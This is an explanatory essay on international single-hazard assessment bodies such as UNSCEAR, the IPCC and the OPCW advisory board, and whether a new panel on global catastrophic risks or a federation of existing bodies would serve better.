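# International assessment bodies for single hazards as models for a catastrophic-risk panel

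## What hazard assessment bodies do

A hazard assessment body is a standing group that reviews existing research on a danger and reports what researchers know about it and how certain they are. Governments have created several, most of them under the United Nations. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) dates from 1955. Other groups cover ozone loss, chemical weapons and asteroids, and since 2025 a UN panel has been studying the effects of nuclear war. The board for pandemics is somewhat different, in that it checks whether countries are prepared for one.

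No single body covers all of these dangers. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, mapped the treaties and organizations for each hazard and found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate responses to them. Some researchers want to fill that gap with a cross-hazard panel, an international body that would assess all global catastrophic risks together. The single-hazard bodies are the closest thing to evidence of how well such a panel would work.

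### Global catastrophic risks and extreme outcomes

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm severe enough to set back human civilization worldwide or end it. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* has a similar definition, which covers events that would significantly harm or set back civilization on a global scale. Its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies.

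Researchers often prefer to define a catastrophe by a numerical threshold. Rhodes and Kemp use the loss of 10 per cent or more of the world's population. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) use the same figure in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), though they call it arbitrary and mention a rival proposal of 25 per cent combined with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They estimate that COVID-19 killed 6 to 20 million people, or around 0.1 per cent of humanity, so a catastrophe that met the 10 per cent threshold would be about a hundred times as deadly. Bressler and Alstott (2023), in *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*, use a stricter definition that includes only the global collapse of civilization or human extinction.

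The Black Death qualifies under some of these definitions but not others. Bressler and Alstott put its death toll at about 13 per cent of the world's population, which is above the 10 per cent threshold but below the 25 per cent one. It also falls outside their own definition, because civilization did not collapse everywhere. A panel's workload would therefore vary noticeably with the definition it inherited.

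An extreme outcome is the most severe part of the range of outcomes a hazard could produce, however unlikely. Every hazard has extreme outcomes, but for most hazards even the worst case stays local. Stauffer and colleagues used 254 survey responses from disaster experts to narrow a UN list of 302 hazards to 10 that could escalate to a global catastrophe. The 10 include deadly pandemics, radiation and nuclear weapons but not asteroids, although the same briefing gives an asteroid impact as its example of an event that could cause extinction directly. The selection therefore probably depends as much on who answered the survey as on the hazards.

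Very unlikely outcomes can still deserve attention if they would kill enough people. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 10 per cent of eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths, which is within the range of estimates for COVID-19. Yet Stauffer and colleagues observe that risk assessments give priority to the likeliest and most frequent events. A body can therefore be thorough and accurate about its hazard and still offer little on the unlikely, extreme outcomes that matter most for global catastrophe.

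The severity of a disaster also depends on exposure (the people and assets in the hazard's way) and vulnerability (the conditions that make them easy to harm), which disaster researchers separate from the hazard itself. International work on asteroids covers these factors unevenly. Rhodes and Kemp found that detection, warning and deflection are well covered, but that the world would have to rely on its general disaster arrangements to survive an impact.

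### Four jobs that are easy to confuse

"Expert panel" is a loose label, and groups that carry it do quite different work.

Hazard assessment bodies, such as UNSCEAR for radiation, read the published research on a hazard and report where it agrees, where it conflicts and how much confidence it deserves.

Bodies that monitor preparedness check whether governments and organizations have bought the supplies and passed the laws they need, and whether they have kept their promises. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank convened in 2018, does this for health emergencies. It could do this well without estimating how likely the next pandemic is.

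Advising a treaty body is narrower than either, because the treaty sets the questions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention with around 500 staff and, on Rhodes and Kemp's figures, about €70 million a year. Its Scientific Advisory Board advises it on what new chemistry means for the ban. When Rhodes and Kemp described the convention on biological weapons, it had a support unit of three people, no inspection regime and very little capacity to review new science. Universities and science academies do some of that reviewing from outside, which Rhodes and Kemp think is important but can lack the legitimacy of a formal process.

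Setting standards means writing the rules or methods that others follow. UNSCEAR estimates how much harm a dose of radiation does, and other organizations use such estimates to set dose limits.

One organization can do several of these jobs, which is partly why people confuse them. Its mandate is the text that sets out what it may examine, for whom, and whether it may recommend action. These differences matter when judging a body's record. A monitoring body that never quantified the worst case has not obviously failed, and if governments ignored a sound assessment, the assessors may still have done exactly what their mandate required.

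### How the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works

Most proposals for new panels copy or reject the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Hughes, in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, explains how the IPCC works to people designing a similar body on drug-resistant infections. The panel's members are 195 governments. They decide to produce a report, elect a bureau of about 40 experts to lead the work, nominate authors and approve the outline. The bureau then selects the authors, who work unpaid in three groups: one on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on cutting emissions. The authors review published research and do no new research for the report. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Finally, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line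 and approve it by consensus. The cycle takes five to seven years.

The IPCC's original mandate went beyond assessment. In 1988 the UN General Assembly also asked it for recommendations, including possible elements of a climate treaty. After the first report in 1990, that task moved to a separate negotiating committee, and the IPCC kept the assessment. It also took on some standard-setting, and since 1999 an IPCC task force has written the methods countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions.

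Line-by-line approval is slow and often bad-tempered, but according to a news agency report in Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026), all governments accept a summary's findings as a factual basis once they have approved it. Reuters, in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), likewise attributes the reports' weight to the combination of hundreds of expert authors and approval by every member state.

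The rule that lets any government hold up the wording of a report also lets it hold up the timetable. In October 2026, governments failed for the sixth meeting running to agree when to publish the next set of climate reports, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) recounts. In December they settled a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable decision again, to a meeting in March 2027. One camp wants all the reports out before governments review their climate efforts in 2028. The other, which includes India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China, wants more time so that scientists from poorer countries can take part properly. Critics attribute the delay to fossil-fuel interests, and for some of those countries they may well be right, but Kenya's representative argues that a fast process would shut people out.

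Consensus might also weaken findings about extreme outcomes. Hughes notes that the process has to accommodate every strongly held objection, and that delegates have reworded and removed sections of summaries. In an online discussion of Bressler and Alstott's proposal, one defender suggested that the IPCC makes more cautious statements than the US government's climate assessment because 195 countries must sign off. This is one person's impression, and nobody in the discussion tested it. But Bressler and Alstott are worried enough about consensus that they would have their panel report disagreements and unlikely outcomes explicitly instead of seeking agreement.

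### What makes an assessment influential

Plenty of careful assessments change nothing. The standard account of why comes from a group of researchers at Harvard and elsewhere. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, argue that information needs three qualities before people will act on it:

- **Relevance**, which they call salience: the information bears on a choice the user actually faces, and arrives in time for it.
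- **Credibility**: the user believes that it meets scientific standards.
- **Legitimacy**: the user believes that the process was fair and took account of the views and interests of those it affects.

Relevance, credibility and legitimacy are all judgments by an audience. The same report can be credible to a ministry of science and illegitimate to a government whose experts had no part in it. Cash and colleagues also think each quality has a threshold, so more of one cannot make up for too little of another. Their example of missing relevance is the Global Biodiversity Assessment. It addressed questions that held little interest for its main intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity treaty, who largely ignored it. Their example of missing legitimacy is the early IPCC, where participants from developing countries objected to how few of their scientists and perspectives the process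 included. Hughes finds traces of that problem decades later. Nearly all the technical support for report teams has historically been based at institutions in rich countries, whose research networks then dominated the result.

Designing a panel is difficult because improving one of the three qualities can weaken another. Letting officials choose the questions makes the answers more relevant, but readers may suspect that politics shaped the science. A panel that excludes officials protects its credibility but risks answering questions nobody asked. Wider participation can make the process fairer but also shift its subject away from what a particular user needs. Sometimes improving one quality also strengthens another, as when local participants contribute knowledge that outside experts lack.

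The 2002 paper rests on case studies of water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. The best-known restatement, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), drew on more than 30 cases, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. A book-length comparison, Mitchell (2006), in *Global environmental assessments*, supports the same three qualities for global environmental policy, and researchers have since used them to study *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*. This body of work is respectable but consists largely of comparisons between cases. Because the qualities depend on how the audience sees a report, an analyst who already knows that governments ignored it can nearly always find one that was missing, so the framework works better as a checklist than as a way to predict which reports will matter.

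Extreme outcomes make it particularly hard for an assessment body to be credible and relevant. Cash and colleagues point out that forecasters gain credibility over time, as users see whether their forecasts were right. A body that assesses nuclear winter cannot build such a record. Opponents of a finding can also exploit uncertainty, which is greatest for the most extreme outcomes. Information that comes long before an issue reaches the political agenda tends to lack relevance, even if it later proves important.

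### The bodies compared

In the table, a "trigger" is a threshold agreed in advance that obliges a body to notify or act once it is crossed. The table includes the IPCC for comparison.

| Hazard | Body | Founded | Who sits on it | Main product | Who receives it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | UNSCEAR | 1955 | Scientists whom member states designate | Reports on radiation doses, effects and risks | UN General Assembly | None |
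| Nuclear war | UN Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War | 2025, after a General Assembly vote in December 2024 | 21 independent experts | A report on physical effects and consequences for society | UN General Assembly | None |
| Chemical weapons | OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | 1998 | Independent experts | Advice on changes in science and technology | OPCW Director-General, then member states | None |
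| Ozone loss | Assessment panels of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty | Late 1980s | Experts from research, government and industry | Assessments at least every four years | Parties to the treaty | No threshold, but the treaty sets a schedule of reviews |
| Asteroids | International Asteroid Warning Network; Space Mission Planning Advisory Group | 2013–14 | Observatories and research institutions; space agencies | Impact warnings; plans for deflection missions | Governments, through UN space bodies | Yes: a 1 per cent chance of impact, for objects above a set size |
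| Pandemics | Global Preparedness Monitoring Board | 2018 | Political leaders and health experts | Reports on the state of preparedness | WHO, the World Bank and governments | None |
| Climate change | IPCC | 1988 | 195 governments, with an elected bureau and volunteer authors | Assessment reports every five to seven years | Governments and UN climate negotiators | None |

Four questions apply to the body in each row: whether it examines extreme outcomes or only likely ones; whether it calculates probabilities, builds scenarios, or asks experts for their judgment; who must respond to its findings; and what changed as a result. Receiving a report does not imply a duty to respond, and the General Assembly promises nothing when it takes note of one. The last question is the hardest to answer, because governments act for many reasons at once and might have adopted the same policy without the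 report. The best evidence is a decision that cites the finding, or one that a rule had tied to the finding in advance.

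## A new panel or a federation of existing bodies

Governments could create a standalone cross-hazard panel with its own mandate, authors and governing assembly. Alternatively, they could form a federation in which UNSCEAR, the ozone panels and the other existing bodies keep their own mandates and each supply part of a common assessment.

Only the standalone panel has a detailed design, which Bressler and Alstott published in 2023. No one appears to have written a full defence of a federation across hazards under that name, so the case for one has to draw on arguments about narrower subjects, such as climate reports or AI.

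### Bressler and Alstott's panel

Bressler and Alstott propose that the UN General Assembly create the panel by resolution, as it endorsed the IPCC in 1988. A hazard would qualify only if it could directly cause collapse or extinction. Poverty and inequality would therefore not get their own reports, though report authors could discuss them as sources of instability that make a catastrophe more likely.

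Bressler and Alstott suggest two working groups to write the reports, but only as an illustration, and they leave the final choice to the panel's governing bodies. One group would cover particular hazards, including nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The other would cover subjects common to all of them, such as how to forecast rare events and how failures spread through complex systems. As at the IPCC, volunteer authors would only review existing literature. Each group would have 5 to 10 paid staff.

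The panel would run on a five-year cycle. Every five years, delegates from all participating countries would meet to elect the leadership and decide which working groups should exist. In between, the groups would publish reports on single topics as they finished them, and each group would end the cycle with a summary of its reports. A single report would go through these steps:

1. The board of a working group proposes a topic. Delegates have one month to vote, and 90 per cent of the votes must be in favour.
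2. The board chooses two team leaders. For a report on a hazard, one is a natural scientist or technical expert and the other a social scientist. One must come from a developing economy and one from a developed economy. They recruit authors, who draft the findings in about a year.
3. Outside experts criticize the draft over several months. A review monitor from outside the working group makes sure that the authors respond, and the panel publishes the criticisms without names.
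4. The authors write a second draft, a technical summary and a summary for policymakers that includes recommendations. Delegates get two months to comment, and they vote on each recommendation so that the authors can see how much support it has.
5. Delegates endorse the findings as a whole, the technical summary section by section, and the summary for policymakers line by line. Everything needs 90 per cent.

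These stages probably add up to around two years, compared with five to seven for an IPCC cycle.

The panel's authors would report disagreement and unlikely outcomes instead of seeking consensus. They would also recommend policies, which the IPCC no longer does. They could recommend untried measures, though Bressler and Alstott want them to rely on earlier research where possible.

With a 90 per cent threshold instead of consensus, no single government could block a recommendation, but an organized bloc still could. If all 193 UN members voted, 174 would have to vote yes, so 20 could block one. NATO has more than 30 members and relies on nuclear deterrence, so its members could remove a recommendation to abolish nuclear weapons. In the vote on topics, delegates who miss the deadline do not count, which makes blocking easier when turnout is low. If only 100 delegates voted, 11 could keep a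 subject off the agenda.

It's unclear how much the 90 per cent rule would have changed at the IPCC. Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, which compares two of the panel's summaries on physical science, describes how governments came to call human influence on the climate "unequivocal". Luxembourg proposed the word and many countries supported it, while Saudi Arabia, China and India objected. Saudi Arabia then accepted a compromise with a small editorial change. Under a 90 per cent rule, the three would have lost the vote. But the word survived anyway, and the IPCC could truthfully claim that every government had agreed to it.

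The voting rule also works against the plan to report disagreement. Bressler and Alstott write that scientific findings would face a lower bar than recommendations, but both require the same percentage of votes. The findings are easier to approve only because delegates judge them in a single vote. An alarming minority view could therefore remain in the full report but be left out of the summary for policymakers, which far more people would read.

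The economist Richard Tol has a more basic objection to bodies that depend on government approval. In *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022), he argues from four case studies that the IPCC is too close to policymakers to criticize their mistakes. One of his examples is that its latest reports largely left out new research on how well climate policies have worked. Four cases picked by a critic can't show how common the problem is, but it would be serious for a panel on global catastrophes. Such a panel might need to criticize governments for neglecting pandemic defences or for how they handle their nuclear weapons, and delegates of those governments would vote on each line. Tol would put national research and higher-education authorities in charge of the IPCC. Bressler and Alstott's delegates would represent their countries both politically and scientifically, so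 they would probably feel much the same pressure.

### The case for a standalone panel

Bressler and Alstott mainly argue that no international expert body has global catastrophe as its only subject. The IPCC and the WHO have to cover their fields broadly, so extreme outcomes compete for space with everything else. Disaster agencies do not fill the gap. According to Rhodes and Kemp, UNDRR and the international framework it oversees concentrate on natural hazards that fall short of a global catastrophe. They also found that climate agreements focus on average outcomes and have no dedicated mechanism for responding quickly to an approaching tipping point.

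The best evidence that a broad body neglects extreme outcomes comes from two studies of the IPCC. One of them, *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), compared how likely different amounts of warming were with how often IPCC reports mentioned them. The reports mentioned warming of 1.5°C and 2°C far more often than its probability justified, and severely neglected warming of 3°C and above.

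In the follow-up a year later, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, Jehn, Kemp and colleagues extracted every temperature in degrees Celsius from the reports the IPCC had published by April 2022. The first four rounds of reports mentioned warming above and below 2°C about equally often. In the sixth round, only 14 per cent of mentions were above 2°C, even though a study the paper cites put the world on course for 2.1 to 3.9°C by 2100. The special report on 1.5°C explains little of this shift, since excluding it lowers the share of mentions at exactly 1.5°C only from 49 to 45 per cent.

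The researchers acknowledge that their method is crude. They checked samples of 60 mentions per temperature by hand to see how many referred to global warming rather than, for instance, local temperatures. About 70 to 90 per cent did for figures up to 4°C, but only 10 to 40 per cent did for higher figures, so the reports contain even less about very high warming than the raw counts suggest.

Critics in an online discussion of the 2022 study thought it had measured the wrong thing. Research on the impacts of climate change relies heavily on RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario that implies about 4.3°C of warming. One critic pointed out that nearly every graph of impacts in the latest report includes it. On this view, the reports mention 1.5°C and 2°C so often because those are the targets in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Jehn replied that mentions of RCP8.5 had risen only about 10 per cent between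 the fifth and sixth rounds, far less than the shift in temperature mentions, but he agreed that the Paris targets were the main cause.

The critics have a good point, because a chapter can describe a 4°C world in detail but mention the temperature only once. The counts show that the IPCC's emphasis moved towards the temperatures governments had chosen as targets, but they are weaker evidence that it ignored research on high warming. Kemp also co-authored both studies and the map of global governance, so these findings are less independent of one another than they might look.

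*Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018) supports the same conclusion by a different method, comparing IPCC estimates with those of individual studies. For high-emissions scenarios, most of the studies' upper estimates were above the IPCC's. The paper suggests this may be partly because consensus among many authors can make them cautious in judging the literature and in choosing which part of the range to emphasize. Higher estimates in individual studies don't show that the IPCC was wrong, and the comparison predates its sixth round of reports. Still, the individual studies would have given a coastal planner a better idea of the worst plausible case.

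If the IPCC's emphasis follows what governments ask about, though, a new panel might develop the same emphasis, because its delegates would approve every topic and every line of the summaries. The defender of the proposal who blamed the IPCC's caution on its 195 members expected something similar from the new panel, but thought its reports would still be useful because they would show which policies were acceptable worldwide. That would be worth knowing, but it is far less than a frank assessment of the worst case. The panel's narrow mandate would at least stop it from filling its reports with milder outcomes.

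Bressler and Alstott next argue that hazards interact. Climate change, for example, could make other catastrophes more likely or more damaging, and neither a climate body nor a body for the other hazard has a mandate that covers the whole problem. Some hazards also cause damage in the same way. Rhodes and Kemp point out that an asteroid more than a kilometre across, a supervolcanic eruption and a large nuclear war could all cool the planet and cause harvests to fail. Research on feeding people through several years without normal harvests would therefore help with all three, but a body that studies only asteroids or only nuclear war has little reason to lead it.

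The remaining argument is that governments need to compare risks on the same basis. Every hazard report would have the same structure and would assess direct and indirect impacts, their severity and scope, timing, and likelihood. Asteroids and supervolcanoes show why this might matter. Rhodes and Kemp cite estimates of one supervolcanic eruption every 17,000 years and one globally catastrophic asteroid impact every several hundred thousand years. Eruptions are therefore well over ten times as frequent. Yet asteroids have a warning network and a group that plans deflection missions, and no global organization has a mandate to manage volcanic risk.

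Governments may still have chosen well. Money spent on asteroids might do more good, because space agencies may be able to deflect an asteroid, while nobody can prevent a supervolcanic eruption. But a government can't weigh that trade-off until somebody compares the two hazards.

Probabilities are harder to compare when they come from different kinds of evidence. Scientists can estimate the frequency of eruptions from the geological record, but nuclear war and advanced AI have no such record, so their probabilities depend largely on expert judgment. If a report printed both kinds of estimate in the same column, readers might trust them equally. Bressler and Alstott would have authors state the uncertainty around each finding so that readers can compare that too, which helps if policymakers read more than the probability itself.

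### Would a new panel politicize the risks?

Bressler also posted the design on the Effective Altruism Forum as *The Intergovernmental Panel On Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (2024). One commenter worried that a panel modelled on the IPCC would make other catastrophic risks as politically divisive as climate change.

The reader argued that the IPCC had its successes when governments were keen to cooperate on the environment, and that even then it failed to change the course of climate policy. Since then, rivalry between states and hostility to international institutions have grown. Appealing to the world's experts might now alienate voters whose support is needed for difficult measures, such as limits on AI development. The reader thought it safer for each country to present the risks in its own terms.

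The proposal's defender replied that national and international reports can coexist, as the US government's climate assessment and the IPCC do, often with some of the same people working on both. The defender also thought the IPCC had reduced conflict over the basic science. Speakers who oppose climate action often make a point of saying they accept its key findings, because they would otherwise look unreasonable.

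The two then agreed that the IPCC had not caused the polarization over climate change, but they still disagreed about the future. The defender cited the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments set up in 2012 along similar lines to the IPCC and which nobody had credibly accused of polarizing its subject. The reader rejected the example because Americans pay too little attention to biodiversity as a national issue for it to become polarized.

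Two bodies with different outcomes are too little evidence to settle this. The answer probably depends on what a panel recommends. A report on finding asteroids would annoy almost nobody, but one that called for nuclear disarmament or a halt to some AI research would immediately make powerful enemies. That seems like a stronger argument against combining assessment with recommendations than against having a panel. A federation would give opponents a less obvious target, since UNSCEAR and the others would keep their own names, but the message would still come from international experts, many working under the UN.

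### The case for a federation

A federation would start with expertise and data that existing bodies have built up over decades. According to Rhodes and Kemp, the WHO works with more than 800 collaborating centres in 80 countries, and the World Organization of Volcano Observatories links 80 observatories in 33 countries. The commission preparing for a global ban on nuclear tests runs seismic monitoring that may also detect volcanic unrest.

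Access to such data depends on relationships that can break down, as the international system for sharing influenza virus samples did in 2006 and 2007. The WHO responded with a way to trace what happened to each sample and a framework that included stockpiles of vaccines and treatments for developing countries. Its member states could negotiate this exchange of samples for benefits because the WHO already had a relationship with health ministries and something to offer them, both of which a new panel would lack.

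A panel that only reviews published work, as Bressler and Alstott's would, has less need for access to data, though access matters more for subjects where the important facts are not public, such as weapons programmes. Much of the data belongs to agencies like the WHO, but a federation's pandemic body might be the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board rather than the WHO itself. A federation made up only of boards and panels could therefore end up with less data than its advocates hope.

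Existing bodies also have standing with governments. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) attributes UNSCEAR's legitimacy partly to General Assembly resolutions that acknowledge its reports. A government that accepts UNSCEAR's findings on radiation might distrust a new panel's chapter on the subject, particularly if the two disagreed. Governments also keep creating bodies that could join a federation. Hughes notes that the IPCC influenced the design of IPBES and that negotiators have looked to it as a model for a new body on chemicals, waste and pollution.

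Cost is a weak argument against a new panel. Bressler and Alstott cite an IPCC budget of roughly $4.5 million a year, which is tiny for governments, and the panel they propose would need at most a few dozen people besides its volunteers. Experts' unpaid time is scarcer than money. Bressler and Alstott expect to draw on some of the same people as the IPCC and the WHO, and a specialist on nuclear winter or dangerous pathogens can serve on only a limited number of panels.

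A federation could begin sooner, because the existing bodies already have staff, rules and budgets. The standalone panel would first need a General Assembly resolution, delegates, an elected board, agreed procedures and approved topics. But a federation that published everything together would have to wait for its slowest member, and the IPCC has failed for years to agree on its own timetable.

A more serious problem is that a federation would inherit the gaps in the current system. Supervolcanoes have no obvious body to represent them, the convention on biological weapons has hardly any capacity to review science, and no body covers hazards that nobody has identified yet. Bodies that say little about extreme outcomes now would not automatically say more after joining a federation. The federation would need some way to ask its members to cover what they currently leave out.

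### Carnegie's argument about AI

The most developed argument against giving one institution the whole job concerns AI alone. Pouget and colleagues wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, after an expert workshop in July 2024. At the time, the UK was leading an international scientific report on advanced AI and UN members were negotiating a scientific panel of their own. Pouget and colleagues argue that no single process could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks, because the requirements conflict:

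- Findings need many participants to win acceptance worldwide, but more participants make the work slower and its purpose less clear.
- Countries have different worries about AI, so a report that interested all of them would cover a lot of topics and lose coherence.
- Peer review makes the evidence more reliable but excludes much of the latest information, which AI companies keep to themselves.
- Officials who help to draft a report are more likely to accept it, but they may also water it down, especially where scientists have to estimate how likely something is.

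Pouget and colleagues therefore propose two reports. The UN would run a broad one over several years, with governments heavily involved, as they are at the IPCC. A separate institution would publish a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year, and independent scientists would control its text. The two teams could share advisers and staff, observe each other's meetings and sign an agreement under which the UN formally requests the independent report as an input. Pouget and colleagues warn against closer ties, because a delay or political dispute in one report could spread to the other.

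Most of these conflicts would affect a cross-hazard panel too. Rival governments would also have to accept a finding about nuclear winter, and they have an interest in its wording. The problem with company data is more specific to AI, although military secrecy creates a similar problem for nuclear and biological weapons. Speed matters much less for hazards such as asteroids, where the science changes slowly enough for a five-year cycle.

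However, this argument supports a federation only indirectly. Pouget and colleagues would divide the work on a single hazard between a slow report that involves governments and a fast one that scientists control. A federation would divide the work by hazard, and each member would still face all four conflicts within its own field. Their reasoning could equally support a standalone panel of independent scientists that fed its reports to the existing bodies. They also concede that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable option.

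A standalone panel may not need formal ties to the UN. The Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change commissioned by the UK government, had no formal place in the UN's work, but the UN used it widely because it was good and relevant. A standalone panel's reports might be used in the same way, though most reports by outsiders are not.

### Three forms a federation could take

The lightest form is a joint special report. Several bodies would agree on one question, such as how to feed the world after a sudden global cooling, and each would contribute authors for its own part. This wouldn't require a new institution or a permanent change to any mandate, and separate bodies have written joint assessments before. Staff of UNDRR, the International Science Council and several research centres did something similar on a small scale when they co-wrote the briefing by Stauffer and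 colleagues. A single report can examine one interaction between hazards in depth, but it can't provide comparisons that governments can update, and nobody is responsible for checking whether it has gone out of date.

The next form is a small secretariat that gives every body a common template. Each body would continue its normal work and also answer a standard set of questions, perhaps the ones in Bressler and Alstott's reports on hazards: how severe the worst outcomes are, how far they would spread, when they could happen and how likely they are. This would provide much of the like-for-like comparison Bressler and Alstott want, without requiring a new assembly.

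Benjamin Preston, a RAND researcher who helped lead chapters in two rounds of IPCC reports, has argued for a similar reform within the IPCC. In Modern Diplomacy's *IPCC’s Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk*, he points out that the IPCC has never defined a catastrophic or existential risk, and that its sixth round of reports uses the words sparingly across more than 10,000 pages. He suggests that the reason may be that "catastrophe" involves a value judgment, that authors are reticent, or that scientists lack shared language for it. He proposes adding criteria for different magnitudes of risk to the guidance that authors already follow. If the IPCC can do that, other bodies could adopt the same criteria.

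The template would only work if members could fill it in. The UN panel on nuclear war, for example, must describe the effects of a war, but its mandate might not let it estimate the probability of one. The monitoring board for pandemics may have no estimate of its own. A secretariat could collect the missing answers from outside experts, but the more it did this, the more it would become the standalone panel that the federation was supposed to make unnecessary.

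The third form is a standing board of the bodies' chairs, who would meet regularly, choose shared questions and sign a common summary. Rhodes and Kemp describe a similar board at the UN, the Chief Executives Board, which is made up of the heads of UN agencies, funds and programmes. It has worked on a common AI strategy and looked at ways to bring long-range foresight into the agencies' work. Cooperation seems to go best between bodies whose work is closely related. The WHO, the UN food agency and the international animal health agency, for example, run a joint early-warning system for diseases that can pass between animals and people. By contrast, the UN Environment Programme is responsible for coordinating environmental treaties, but Rhodes and Kemp found that it has struggled to do so, partly because it lacks resources.

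A board of chairs would probably have the same difficulty. Each chair answers to a different group of governments, and none would have the authority to make another body study something. Each would also have a reason to present their own hazard as the most urgent, which is a problem if the board is meant to compare hazards.

Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2019), in *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, propose a permanent technical body on global catastrophic risks that falls between the two options. It would advise the UN's legislative organs, publish its reports independently and use risk-assessment methods from the insurance industry. It could have a subgroup for each risk. If existing bodies supplied the subgroups, it would be close to a federation, with a central staff who could demand comparable answers and find people to cover hazards that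 no existing body covers. If it recruited its own experts, it would be a standalone panel with more working groups than Bressler and Alstott's. The proposal is part of a much larger reform of the UN that includes a world parliamentary assembly, but the advisory body does not seem to depend on the rest.

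## Two other views: single-hazard bodies and follow-through

Some specialists would fill the gaps one hazard at a time, by creating an expert body just for pandemics or just for biological weapons. Others think governments already receive plenty of reports and instead need something that makes them act on one.

### A panel for pandemics

The most developed proposal for a new single-hazard body is an Intergovernmental Panel on Pandemics, modelled on the IPCC and IPBES. An expert panel commissioned by the G20 endorsed the idea in 2021, as have several groups of researchers. *Pathways to an Intergovernmental Panel on Pandemics* (Carlson, Trisos and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could set up such a body and what it would do.

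The WHO already has several advisory groups on pandemics, but they usually have 10 to 30 members and narrow tasks. Carlson and colleagues also think that expert bodies concentrate on whatever mattered most in the last outbreak. For example, COVID-19 drew attention to contact between people and wild animals. Yet influenza has caused more modern pandemics than any other pathogen, and the next pandemic disease could be sexually transmitted. A large permanent panel could look beyond any one outbreak.

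Carlson and colleagues would ask the panel how often rare, high-impact events such as global epidemics occur, which is close to what a cross-hazard panel would want to know. But their list of questions also includes misinformation, social inequality and the economic cost of restrictions, so extreme outcomes might have to compete with other topics for space, as they do at the IPCC.

Governments could found the panel themselves, as they did IPBES, or create it through the UN or a treaty. They have already passed up one chance to use a treaty. Early in the negotiations on the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, Bangladesh and a group of African countries proposed a panel on pandemic science and technology, but negotiators dropped the idea from the drafts after the sixth session. They also cut back and eventually removed a committee of experts that would have advised the treaty's members. The agreement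 adopted in May 2025 contains neither the panel nor the committee.

Like the IPCC, the panel would be cheap to run, but if it copied the IPCC's procedures, its first report might not appear until the late 2030s. Carlson and colleagues suggest publishing quick surveys of the evidence early on and having WHO advisory groups update the panel's findings between reports.

They expect an intergovernmental panel to have more influence than the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board because governments would take part in the work and formally receive the results. They admit that this would also let governments fight over sensitive findings. Eight of the 21 authors have worked with the IPCC or IPBES, so they know the model's faults firsthand, though they may also be more attached to it than outsiders are.

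### A science board for the biological weapons treaty

Arms control offers another model for filling gaps one at a time. Supporters of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board say it has kept the chemical weapons ban up to date with new science, and in 2024 some of them recommended it as a model for other disarmament treaties.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the obvious candidate. In 2022 its members decided to develop a mechanism for scientific advice and set up a working group, open to all members, to design it. According to Richard Guthrie's report on the talks, *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025), the chair drew on the chemical weapons board for his proposal.

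The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) sets out how the mechanism would work:

1. The treaty's members choose broad themes by consensus at their review conference, which they hold every five years. Their annual meetings can add specific topics within those themes.
2. A review group, to which every member country can nominate one expert, writes a general review each year.
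3. A committee of 25 experts, who serve as individuals, takes that review and produces its own report with findings and recommendations.
4. If a subject needs more specialized knowledge, a temporary group of up to 15 people studies it.

The mechanism could advise governments but not make policy, and it would end unless the next review conference renewed it. The draft would also give the treaty's support unit three more full-time staff, as many as the whole unit had when Rhodes and Kemp described it.

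The experts would work by consensus but record minority views. CBW Events (2025) points out that scientists often use "consensus" to mean broad agreement, while diplomats use it to mean that nobody actively objects. If the experts followed the diplomats' definition, one government's nominee might be able to hold up a report. Recording minority views would help only if that nominee accepted being in the minority.

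The 2022 conference had urged the working group to finish by the end of 2025, but the group missed that target. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recounts that when the group's session closed in December, delegates were just starting page 21 of a 29-page draft and had agreed on about half the text. The revised draft was four pages longer.

Progress since then looks impressive on paper. In February 2026 delegates settled on a committee of "up to 25" experts, and CBW Events (2026) reports that they agreed to fund it from the treaty's compulsory contributions. *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that by late August they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes progress on annual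 reporting in particular.

That percentage overstates the group's progress, because countries can go back on any paragraph if the group fails to adopt the whole report (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The chair had also set aside some of the hardest questions, including whether the new bodies must decide everything by consensus. Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and either could block it.

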